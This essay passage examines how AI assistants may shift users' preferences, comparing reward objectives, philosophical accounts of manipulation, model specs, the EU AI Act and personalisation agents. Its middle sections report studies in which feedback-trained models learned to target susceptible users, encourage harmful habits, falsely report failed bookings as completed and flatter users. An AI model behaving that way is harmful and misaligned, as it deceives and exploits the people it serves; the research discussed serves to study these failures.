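A designer could replace θₜ with θ₀ in the formula, so that only the initial Bob's judgment counts. Each showing then lowers the total by 100, however much a later Bob would enjoy it, so the system never shows him the content.

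This works because Bob started with views that most people would want the system to leave alone. If he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep feeding him conspiracy theories and draw him back if he lost interest, because his new opinion wouldn't count. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They describe a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot encourages those patterns, although he might otherwise have come to question them. Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, because someone held in one frame of mind may repeat the same preferences. An outdated memory profile could similarly hold Mara to her old preferences.

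Judging an assistant by a person's initial preferences can even require it to change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. An assistant could motivate him to start, but once he became a poet, he would hate it. If only his original preferences count, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he becomes.

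### The other six objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what each one recommends for Bob, who starts with his ordinary views, and for Derek, who starts with his ambition.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Show Bob the content? | Push Derek into poetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Yes | No |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | No | Yes |
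| Final reward | The person's at the end | Yes | Yes |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts reward | Those of the person they would have become without the assistant | No | Yes |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the assistant must not alter how they develop | No | No |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version that the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
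| ParetoUD | Those of every version the person could become | No | No |

Final reward permits the most influence, because the assistant can ignore every earlier objection if the person is pleased at the end. The assistant would show Bob the content even if there were only one step, because Bob would give that step 100 points once the content had changed him, but 10 if he were left alone.

Myopic reward, which counts only the next step, removes any benefit from changing Bob now to please him later, but it also ignores later harm. In the paper's example, clickbait wins a click today but makes the user trust the recommendations less tomorrow. A myopic system shows it anyway, while a system that optimises over a longer period might not. If Bob already believes in conspiracies, the myopic system will also keep showing them to him.

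The natural shifts reward allows people to outgrow their old views, but only if they would have done so without the assistant. It gives the assistant no credit for helping someone reach a better view than they would have reached on their own. It also fails in Derek's case, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so the assistant still pushes him into poetry.

Constrained real-time reward protects both men by banning all influence. A tutor or therapy chatbot couldn't do its job under this rule, because its purpose is to change how someone thinks. In most of the paper's examples, the rule makes doing nothing the best option.

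How well privileged reward works depends on which version of the person the designer chooses as the judge. Choosing Bob as he is now gives a sensible answer, but choosing the ambitious Derek makes Derek miserable. Some proposals would have the assistant serve the person as they would be if they knew more and thought more clearly, but nobody can ask that hypothetical person what they want.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence only when every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as having no assistant. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all think either career would be better than staying undecided, so the assistant may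 argue for one of the careers. But every version has a veto, including versions that may never exist. If Mara could turn into someone who resented all career advice, that possible Mara could stop the assistant from mentioning the promotion.

These small, invented examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real users.

### Why the mathematics cannot tell welcome influence from unwelcome

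Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she rates being left alone at 10 points and a nudge at −100. A nudge gives her energy, and she then rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even when she imagines being tired again.

Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, and she changes in the same way. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. A formula that uses only the states, actions, probabilities and scores can't produce both results, because its inputs are the same in each case.

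A reader might argue that better scores would tell Bob and Diana apart, since Bob surely objects to becoming a conspiracy theorist more deeply than Diana objects to being nagged. Carroll and colleagues accept that the scores are incomplete, but doubt that anyone could collect everything they leave out. Asking for stronger scores doesn't help much either. If the present Bob scored his objection high enough to outweigh all the later rewards, the conspiracy theorist he becomes could raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

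The model also omits how a change comes about. The assistant might tell Mara that job A's working week is really 60 hours, and she might lose interest in the job. Or it might wear her down until she stops asking about the job. The model treats each as a move from one cognitive state to another, and both cases could have the same scores before and after. Moral tests for legitimate influence mostly concern the difference between informing her and wearing her down. Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting people score the change itself, as well as the actions before and after it, might capture some of that difference.

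Armstrong and Mindermann's proof is about an observer who can't tell what a person wants. In this case, the assistant knows exactly what every version of the person wants but still can't work out which version to serve.

### Models that learned whom to exploit

The Bob example shows what an ideal optimiser would do, but a real training process might never find such a policy. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from the user's point of view. The researchers then trained the model on the best-rated sixteenth of conversations, treated as thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth, treated as thumbs-down.

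The experiments used four settings. Users talked about a harmful habit as if to a therapist, tried to make a booking through a tool that always failed, asked whether to try something risky, or raised a political question. When every user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged the habits, said that failed bookings had gone through, left out the dangers of the risky activity and agreed with extreme political views. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

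Few real users would reward a therapist for encouraging their addiction, so the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and behaved well with nearly everyone else. It recognised them from background notes, similar to a memory profile, that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

The model could identify susceptible users even without obvious clues in the notes. In one version, half the users were susceptible, and the notes differed only in saying that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red. In another version, both groups started with identical messages, so the model had to work out who was susceptible during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

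Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, even as three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned a crude way of changing users to make them easier to satisfy. It talked them out of wanting a booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

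Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse on these tests than the original model, because general tests rarely contain the cues that trigger the bad behaviour.

The risky-advice setting comes closest to Bob's case. Users who took the risk had a good experience and then rated the model's later messages more highly, so the model was rewarded for persuading them to take it. The researchers admit that this setup is unrealistic. In the other settings, the model mostly exploited weaknesses that users already had. Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming, and distinguish it from tampering, which would change someone's preferences or values more deeply and lastingly. All the users were simulated, and the models are well out of date. The study shows that this kind of training can produce targeted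 manipulation, but not how common such manipulation is in commercial assistants.

### The GPT-4o update

Five months after that study appeared, a milder version of the problem affected real ChatGPT users. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

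The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence that memory generally did so. Because OpenAI made the changes together, we can't tell from its account how much of the effect came from the ratings.

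The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. In small trials, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the model because of the users' response. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good.

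Later research suggests that this was more than one company's mistake. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to real conversations with Claude that could disempower them in ways they would regret. A model trained to judge replies by whether they were helpful, honest and harmless also sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply. The paper allows for a less worrying explanation, that many people simply want to defer to an assistant. Even so, a developer who trained on these ratings would reward the conversations that users were more likely to regret.

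Training on ratings doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that training on people's preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the model's highest-scoring replies before training. In experiments, this imbalance predicted which way models changed, so a developer could check for it before training instead of waiting for users to complain.

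Better models won't necessarily solve the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) states that larger models are more sycophantic because they are better at inferring and mirroring a user's biases. The mirroring that Jain and colleagues measured fits this explanation, though their result for GPT 5.1 suggests that sycophancy isn't inevitable.

### Do today's assistants have this incentive?

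Bob's system can score higher by changing him because his later rewards count towards its score. A developer could reply that assistants don't learn this way. Training usually scores one reply or one short conversation at a time and pools the scores of many people. If Mara gives a thumbs-up today, the model's score doesn't depend on how easy she will be to please in six months, so training doesn't reward changing her.

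This is partly right. Bob's system accepts bad ratings now in return for better ones later, but training only on immediate ratings doesn't reward that. When feedback comes from paid raters, the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it, so it can't exploit that person's particular weaknesses. Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harm when they trained over as many as ten turns rather than one or two. But training over longer conversations was unstable, so this is weak evidence that optimising over a longer period is harmless.

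Pooling feedback across users protects them less than it seems to. The model that targeted 2% of users learned from all users' pooled ratings. If people change in similar ways, a model can learn from thousands of other users what makes someone like Mara easier to please, and apply it to her.

Optimising only for the short term doesn't rule out influence either. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary training on human preferences to the final-reward objective, because a rater judges a reply after reading all of it, so the reply gets credit for winning the rater over as they read. They concede that this stretches the idea of a preference change. The more practical problem is that training on single replies ignores later effects, good or bad. If a reply praising Mara's decision to skip the promotion earns five stars tonight and she regrets the decision in the spring, the training doesn't count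 her regret against the reply.

Taking a longer view is the obvious remedy, but it helps only if the later measure would detect the harm, for example by asking people whether they stand by what they decided. In its first statement about GPT-4o, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But if a developer simply adds up a user's satisfaction over many months, it creates the same incentive that Bob's system had.

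A developer can also adopt a long-run objective without meaning to. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that always picks the video with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session. Each time the company retrains it on what users did next, its predictions include the effects of its earlier choices. If those predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning for the long run, even though the recommender seems to optimise only one step ahead. The same would happen to an assistant whose developer scored each reply by whether the user was still subscribing three months later. Real predictions are noisy and users' habits change, and Carroll and colleagues say nobody has yet studied how far this weakens the effect in practice.

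Choosing between finished models can have a similar result. OpenAI's pre-release trials compare usage patterns as well as ratings. If a company keeps whichever version people return to most, it may select one that makes them want to return, even if it never trained a model on anyone's long-run feedback. A trial lasting a few days would miss a change that takes months, but a company that tracks subscriptions across releases might detect it.

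## When influence on a person's values is manipulation

An assistant may change what people want even if nobody at the company planned it. Whether the change wrongs anyone depends partly on how it happens, which philosophers discuss mainly in their work on manipulation.

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons to weigh, and with coercion, which leaves her only one acceptable option. An employer who threatens to fire Mara unless she works Saturdays coerces her, but she still understands her situation. A manipulator interferes with how she makes up her mind. Philosophers disagree about what that interference consists of.

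### Four accounts and their counterexamples

On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. The standard example is the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice makes someone buy a Coke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) explains why this account is hard to turn into a definition. Read strictly, it excludes guilt trips, because someone who gives in to one has thought about it. If it instead covers any influence that works by something other than reasons, it includes even gruesome warnings about smoking and wearing a smart suit to a job interview.

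In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to those relevant to the decision. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. An influencer manipulates someone by trying to move a lever away from what the influencer considers its ideal setting. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that her employer may lay people off. What he says is true, but he says it because Jill is easier to bully when she is anxious.

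The difficult case for this account is a sincere influencer, such as the philosopher Gillian Brock's example of an advertiser who uses non-rational methods but believes in the product. Noggle replies that this advertiser isn't manipulating anyone, just as a sincere flat-earther isn't lying, though the conduct may be wrong for other reasons. This reply is harder to accept for an AI assistant, which may have no view about what Mara ought to attend to. Michael Klenk's account handles the assistant better. On his view, a manipulator influences someone without caring whether the method reveals any reasons to them. An assistant that had learned to say whatever wins approval would therefore be manipulative, even if it never tried to mislead anyone. But Klenk's account may count too much as manipulation, since people often adopt a cheerful tone without asking whether it gives anyone a reason.

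Nagging and sulking don't mislead anyone, but they make it unpleasant to refuse. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug mainly because the doctor would be upset otherwise. They place manipulation between persuasion and coercion, as pressure that a person could resist but would find it awkward to resist. But manipulation doesn't require pressure, because Iago manipulates Othello with hints about his wife without pressuring him. Pressure also isn't always manipulative. If employer B truthfully tells Mara that it needs her answer by Friday, it puts her under pressure but doesn't manipulate her.

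*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. This fits an advert that reaches people when they are lonely. It doesn't fit a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the parent knows what the teenager is doing. A parent who gives in seems to have been neither persuaded nor coerced, since they heard no good reason to buy the phone and could have refused. This counts against defending the definition by saying that anyone who sees the influence and gives in has been either persuaded or coerced.

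Noggle has since tried to unite these accounts by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Iago's victim is wrong about the facts, while the nagged parent makes the mistake of acting against their own better judgment. Shlomo Cohen argues that no definition will work, because manipulation is a matter of degree and depends on a cluster of features, none of them essential. Anne Barnhill's advice is probably the most useful for people who build assistants. She recommends finding the feature of the influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem.

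### When the influencer is an AI system

These accounts were developed to describe manipulation by people, who usually know what they are trying to do. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) consider systems that might manipulate even though their designers never intended it. They identify four features that a definition of manipulation could use, and a difficulty with each, but don't settle on a definition.

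| Feature | Meaning | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing the person increases the system's reward in training | A system may never learn to act on the incentive, and an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance |
| Intent | The system can be understood as planning how its behaviour will serve an objective | Researchers have no agreed way to measure it, but without it, a harmful reply that a system tries once at random would count |
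| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Few people know how a model was trained or how it works, so most of its replies are covert in some respect |
| Harm | The person is worse off than if the system had not acted | Registering people as organ donors by default exploits their inertia but may harm nobody |

Developers can look for signs of intent in a machine, though it may seem the hardest of these to find. Carroll and colleagues suggest checking whether a system adapts its behaviour in a way that maintains its influence. Suppose an assistant usually discusses pay first, which moves most people towards the better-paid job. A developer could test it on people who are put off that job by talk of money. An assistant that still opens with pay is probably following a habit, while one that switches to whatever moves them towards the better-paid job is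 behaving as though its goal is to get them to choose it.

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing manipulation during a conversation, counts influence as covert only when it serves an objective hidden from the user. This test is easier to apply, since Mara can learn that an assistant earns a commission without learning how a neural network works. Hidden objectives are also dangerous. The paper cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even when nobody had told the agents which tactics to use.

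Some researchers avoid defining harm by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that tutoring software would also be manipulative by that definition.

### The argument that all elicitation manipulates

A developer can remove a hidden commission, but every question has some wording and every list has some order. This suggests an argument that would condemn asking altogether:

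1. Every way of eliciting a constructed preference influences that preference.
2. The person did not choose that influence.
3. Unchosen influence on a person's values is manipulation.
4. Therefore, every way of eliciting a constructed preference manipulates the person.

The experiments on choosing, pricing and matching support the first premise for preferences that people form as they answer. The premise doesn't apply to Mara's refusal to sell predatory loans, which she had decided on before anyone asked. The argument also has a gap, because its first premise is about preferences and its third is about values. A question about salary may change the rate Mara names without making her care less about her daughter. But the gap doesn't defeat the argument, because such rates are what an assistant that learns tradeoffs is trying to learn, and people tend to keep later answers consistent with earlier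 ones.

The second premise is true of most questions. The assistant could ask Mara whether she would like to start with pay or with hours, but the wording of that offer could influence her too. She can at least agree to the process as a whole, as patients agree to therapy knowing that it may change how they think. Her agreement would cover an honest attempt to help her work out what she wants, but not questions designed to make her want something else.

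The third premise is false as it stands, because influence that a person didn't choose isn't always manipulation. Mara's father fell ill, which changed how much she cares about living near him, but nobody manipulated her. Limiting the premise to influence by other people wouldn't fix it. A former employee told Mara, unasked, that job A's working week is really 60 hours, which gave her a good reason to reconsider. Even if the premise also excluded influence that works by giving reasons, it would still be too broad. It would cover the order of a list, but also the warm smile of an interviewer who happens to be in a good mood, which isn't manipulation.

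Not every frame is acceptable, even though some framing is unavoidable. Some defenders of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, argue that deliberate framing isn't manipulative, because a doctor has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He takes advantage of the crowding to shove a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that he couldn't avoid some bumping doesn't excuse the shove.

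A better reply to the argument is that manipulation depends on why the assistant chose the frame and whether Mara could notice and resist it. The subway story supports the first part. An assistant that starts with hours because Mara mentioned them first differs from one that starts with hours to make her choose B. But sometimes nobody chose the frame for a reason. Suppose a developer finds that starting with pay lowers the value people put on a free hour by $5, and leaves the order alone because changing it would be a nuisance. Nobody picked the order for its effect, but the developer knew the effect when deciding to keep it. Klenk would call this manipulation, and Noggle would call it a different kind of fault.

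The second part of the reply is weaker. Jones's rival notices the shove and still ends up on the platform. Mara may know that the first number mentioned in a conversation sways people without knowing how far to correct for it. Most of the influences she fails to notice are also harmless. But when she can't notice or resist an influence, she can't protect herself from it, so she depends on the assistant's care.

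A defensible third premise must be much narrower. Influence on someone's values is manipulation when the influencer chooses it for its effect without caring whether it helps the person see her reasons, and arguably also when the influencer knows of a distorting effect and ignores an easy way to reduce it. On that premise, the argument shows only that some questions are manipulative. An assistant that asks about Mara's tradeoff in two ways and shows her that her answers conflict has still influenced her, but it has also made it possible for her to see how.

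### Three tests of a change in values

Nobody can examine the purpose of every reply in a year of conversations. If Mara values free time more by the end of that year, a test that applies to the change itself would help.

Alan Strudler suggests that manipulation works only because the person is unaware of how it works, so one test is whether the influence survives after the assistant tells Mara what it did. If she learned why it had pointed out that job B would free 69 eight-hour days, she would probably still care about the days. But a guilt trip that she sees and gives in to anyway would also pass this test. Some good influences would fail it, because a coach who praises Mara's small improvements to build her confidence may get worse results after explaining the method.

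Another test is whether the person endorses the change on reflection. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could ask users whether they approve of a change after it has happened. This respects what people say about their own lives, but thorough manipulation also changes the values they use to judge the change. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, for example, he would approve of having become one.

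The literature on adaptive preferences describes a less obvious version of this problem. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster is concerned with preferences that adjust to what is available without the person noticing, as opposed to a deliberate decision to want less. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have argued for similar reasons that the contentment of people who live in severe deprivation is poor evidence that they have enough. Suppose the assistant keeps hinting that Mara wouldn't get the promotion, and she stops wanting it. She might sincerely say that she is happier without the ambition. A partial check is to see whether she would take the promotion if she could have it. If her manager offered it outright and she accepted at once, her indifference had probably been an adjustment to bad odds.

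This idea is dangerous for an assistant to apply, though, because people do give up ambitions for good reasons. An assistant that could dismiss Mara's contentment as adaptive would have an excuse to overrule anything she said.

The assistant could instead ask her beforehand which changes she would welcome. That works for requests such as help with exercising more, but L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes choices where it fails. Paul argues that people can't know what having a first child will be like for them until they have one, and that having the child may change what they care about. Ten years ago, Mara could not have said what her daughter's bedtime would be worth to her. Her earlier self lacked the experience and her present self was partly shaped by it, so neither can judge impartially. Paul suggests deciding whether one wants to discover what the new life is like.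 An assistant could ask Mara whether she wants to discover this about a four-day week. If she says yes, the assistant still doesn't have her permission to steer what she finds.

The philosopher John Christman applies the endorsement test to the process that formed a desire rather than to the result. He holds that a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted that process had she paid attention to it. Mara might be glad to value her evenings more and still object if she learned that the assistant had praised her every time she mentioned them. This is the most promising form of the test, but it needs the condition that nothing has impaired her ability to reflect, because she might also approve of the process if the assistant had made her doubt her own judgment. To apply that condition, someone else has to recognise when her reflection is impaired, which is most of what a theory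 of manipulation was supposed to explain.

Reversibility is easier to check, but it doesn't show whether the influence was fair. Mara can't unlearn that job A's week is really 60 hours, yet nobody wronged her by telling her. If a seller frightens her into buying a fully refundable service, she can undo the purchase, but the seller still manipulated her. A changed value may also be reversible only in theory, because she would have to want the old one back. Reversibility is still a good reason to prefer one experiment over another when the assistant isn't sure what is good for her, because it limits the damage of a mistake.

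### Four cases

The accounts disagree less about particular replies than about definitions.

| What the assistant does | Leads her astray, on Noggle's account | Covertly exploits a weakness | Applies pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminds Mara of a wish she stated | No | No | No |
| Opens with salary because it tilts her answer | Yes, unless it thinks she gives pay too little weight | Yes | No |
| Uses an inferred fear of regret to sell her a service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
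| Quietly agrees with a value she never voiced | Not if it takes its guess to be true | Covert, but it may exploit nothing | No |

In the first case, Mara said in January that she wanted to be home for her daughter's bedtime. In March she is leaning towards job A, and the assistant reminds her of what she said. The wish is hers, it bears on the decision, and she can answer that things have changed. Noggle counts it as counsel to direct someone's attention to what seems relevant. The case would be different if she had also said she wanted to save for a deposit on a flat, and the assistant left that out to steer her towards B. It would also be different if the assistant held the reminder until she was upset after missing a bedtime, as Jack waits for a chance to use Jill's anxiety.

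Opening with salary is manipulation because the assistant chose it to tilt Mara's answer. The assistant had to start somewhere, and the same opening would be innocent if it had picked the topic at random. On Noggle's account, it also isn't manipulation if the assistant sincerely thinks Mara neglects money and is trying to correct this. Even then, the assistant should tell her that it thinks she undervalues pay, so that she can argue with that claim, which she can't do if it only changes the order of a list.

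The sale is the clearest case of manipulation. Suppose the assistant has inferred from Mara's late-night messages that she dreads regretting her choice of job, and a coaching firm uses that inference to sell her a $400 course. The firm tells her that people who get this decision wrong think about it for years. It profits by playing on a fear she never mentioned and making that fear larger than the decision warrants. The course might still be good, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that manipulation can benefit its target and still be wrong, so the benefits of a nudge don't settle whether it is acceptable. An honest discussion of which choice she might regret would be fine, because regret is relevant to choosing a job.

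The last case is the hardest. The assistant has guessed that Mara puts time ahead of her career, and when she asks about the promotion, it advises her as though she had said so. It may have no aim beyond being helpful. If it believes its guess, it has made a mistake about her but, on Noggle's account, has not manipulated her. It has still been careless, because she can't see that the advice rests on a guess and the assistant could have told her in one sentence. On the narrower premise, this becomes manipulation if the assistant agrees because agreement wins approval, or if its developer knows that such guesses influence people and lets them go unstated.

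### Company and legal rules

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how their models should behave, and these documents rule out the sale to Mara more clearly than the quiet agreement. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, told models to avoid "steering users with an agenda", which would forbid opening with salary because of the effect it would have. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) opposed using OpenAI's models to manipulate people or undermine their autonomy. It also barred the assistant from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or other providers of language models. In its example, when a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, the assistant says that the free plan may be enough.

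That clause would not have covered the coaching firm, which doesn't provide language models. The same document allowed a shop's assistant to steer customers towards the shop's own products. The sale to Mara is unacceptable because it uses her fear, so the broader rule on manipulation has to be the one that prohibits it. The 2025 version also instructed the assistant to assume, unless it had evidence otherwise, that users have a weak preference for self-actualisation, kindness and the pursuit of truth. Most people would accept those assumptions, but a user may never have voiced those values.

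OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists human agency among five underlying values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports as meaning strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection explains how conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what a person prefers, which is at issue when an assistant agrees with a guess. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. Opening with salary is a difficult case because a transcript would look the same whatever the reason for the order.

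The Model Spec also describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which is not always how they do behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". On the day of the revision, OpenAI made GPT-6 less likely to flatter users on its Free and Go plans but left the main GPT-6 model on Plus and Pro unchanged, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

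Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026) comes closer to the philosophers' accounts. It tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's rational agency, and to appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, much as Noggle's ideal for emotions requires. It also treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. This is the openness test, and it has the same gap, because an assistant that sincerely believed its guess about Mara would have nothing it was uncomfortable disclosing.

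The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and its threshold is much higher. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely.

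The word "purposefully" could have limited the ban to systems built to manipulate. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, which discussed the draft law, proposed reading the word in terms of incentives and intent, so that the ban would cover a systematic pattern of behaviour in the system but not accidents. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 take a similarly broad view. Under them, a system can fall under the ban if it has learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, even if its provider never intended this. The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

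Mara's cases would mostly fall outside Article 5. Losing $400 on a course is probably not significant harm, and a fear of regret is not one of the listed vulnerabilities. The sale might still breach the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices. If being asked about salary first led her to take a job that damaged her health, the harm could be serious enough, but she would have to show that the order of the questions changed her decision. She can't show that from her own conversation, because it would require comparing many users who got the questions in different orders, and only the company has those records.

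## Combining questions, inference and correction

Mara can't see the company's records, so she needs chances to correct wrong guesses during the conversation. Questions, inference and correction fail in different circumstances, so an assistant can combine them. It could tentatively infer her tradeoffs, check whether that estimate applies to the current request, ask her when a mistake would be serious enough to justify a question, act, accept her corrections, and let old estimates expire. Researchers have tested several of these steps, mostly separately and on simpler preferences than hers.

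The first step is the least accurate, even if the assistant discounts choices that its own advice influenced. But a rough guess still helps the assistant choose a question. If Mara often complains about missing bedtimes, the assistant can ask about evening work before it asks about holidays.

### Asking before and correcting after

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk et al., 2026) tests an agent, built on GPT-4o, that keeps short notes on each user. Before acting on a request, the agent searches its notes, and if they don't resolve an ambiguity, it asks one question and saves the answer. If the user objects to the result, a language model judges whether the objection contains anything worth saving. If it does, the agent adds a note or rewrites the most similar one.

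In the paper's example, Kate asks for a drink on three days. On the first day, the agent asks what she likes and brings a Coke. On the second, she is sleepy and it brings another Coke, so she explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third, it brings tea, but she has switched to coffee. Asking prevented a mistake on the first day, but the agent had no reason to ask on the other two because it thought it already knew the answer.

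Liang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the agent handles T requests, a fraction γ of them are ambiguous, and the user's preferences change at most K times. For each ambiguous request, the agent asks k questions, each with m possible answers that divide the remaining possibilities evenly. If it also corrects its notes after the first mistake that follows each change, the expected number of mistakes is at most:

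K + γ · T · m⁻ᵏ

If 80 of 200 requests are ambiguous, the person's preferences change three times, and the agent asks one four-way question each time, it makes 3 + 80/4 = 23 mistakes. An agent that never asks has to guess on all 80 ambiguous requests.

An agent that never takes correction can miss a change in what the user wants. Suppose no request seems ambiguous, and the user switches from one option to another at a random moment. The requests look the same before and after the switch, so the agent can't tell when to change. Over 200 requests, it will make at least 50 mistakes on average, while an agent that learns from its first mistake will make one. The proof assumes that users answer truthfully and that every mistake is followed by a correction that identifies the right action.

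### The four-phase test

Liang and colleagues then tested the agent with 40 simulated users on household tasks, such as fetching a drink or putting something away, and with 20 on online shopping. In phase 1, the agent started with no notes and learned from questions and corrections. In phase 2, it faced new tasks with only its notes. In phase 3, the researchers changed every user's preferences and repeated the tasks from phase 1, and in phase 4 they tested the revised notes. The table gives success rates for phases 2 and 4.

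| Agent | Household, phase 2 | Household, phase 4 | Shopping, phase 2 | Shopping, phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Memory and questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Memory and corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Memory, questions and corrections | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

After preferences had changed, removing corrections lowered performance on household tasks by 33 percentage points. The agent that could only ask questions then did worse than one with no memory, because its outdated notes left it confident and it stopped asking. In shopping, the same agent improved between the two tests, so questions can sometimes reveal a change, but it was still 14 points behind the full system.

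Removing questions lowered performance by only 0.5 to 3.4 points. But the test phases measure what the agent had learned by the end of its training, and questions help most at the beginning. In one example, the agent without questions brought a user coffee because coffee is popular, and found out that she wanted herbal tea only when she complained. That kind of mistake is easy to tolerate when the task is bringing a drink, but not when it is writing a letter to turn down a job.

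All the users were simulated, which favours corrections in particular. A language model played the household users, and a fixed set of rules judged the purchases and named the feature that was wrong. These users noticed every mistake, and their preferences had changed completely, in some cases to the exact opposite. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that real people can give confused or mistaken feedback, which their system doesn't handle. Real people also let mistakes pass, and the agent keeps its notes unchanged when nobody objects. Some mistakes take time to notice. Mara would know at once that she had the wrong drink, but she might need six months to realise that she had taken the wrong job.

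### Deciding whether a note applies

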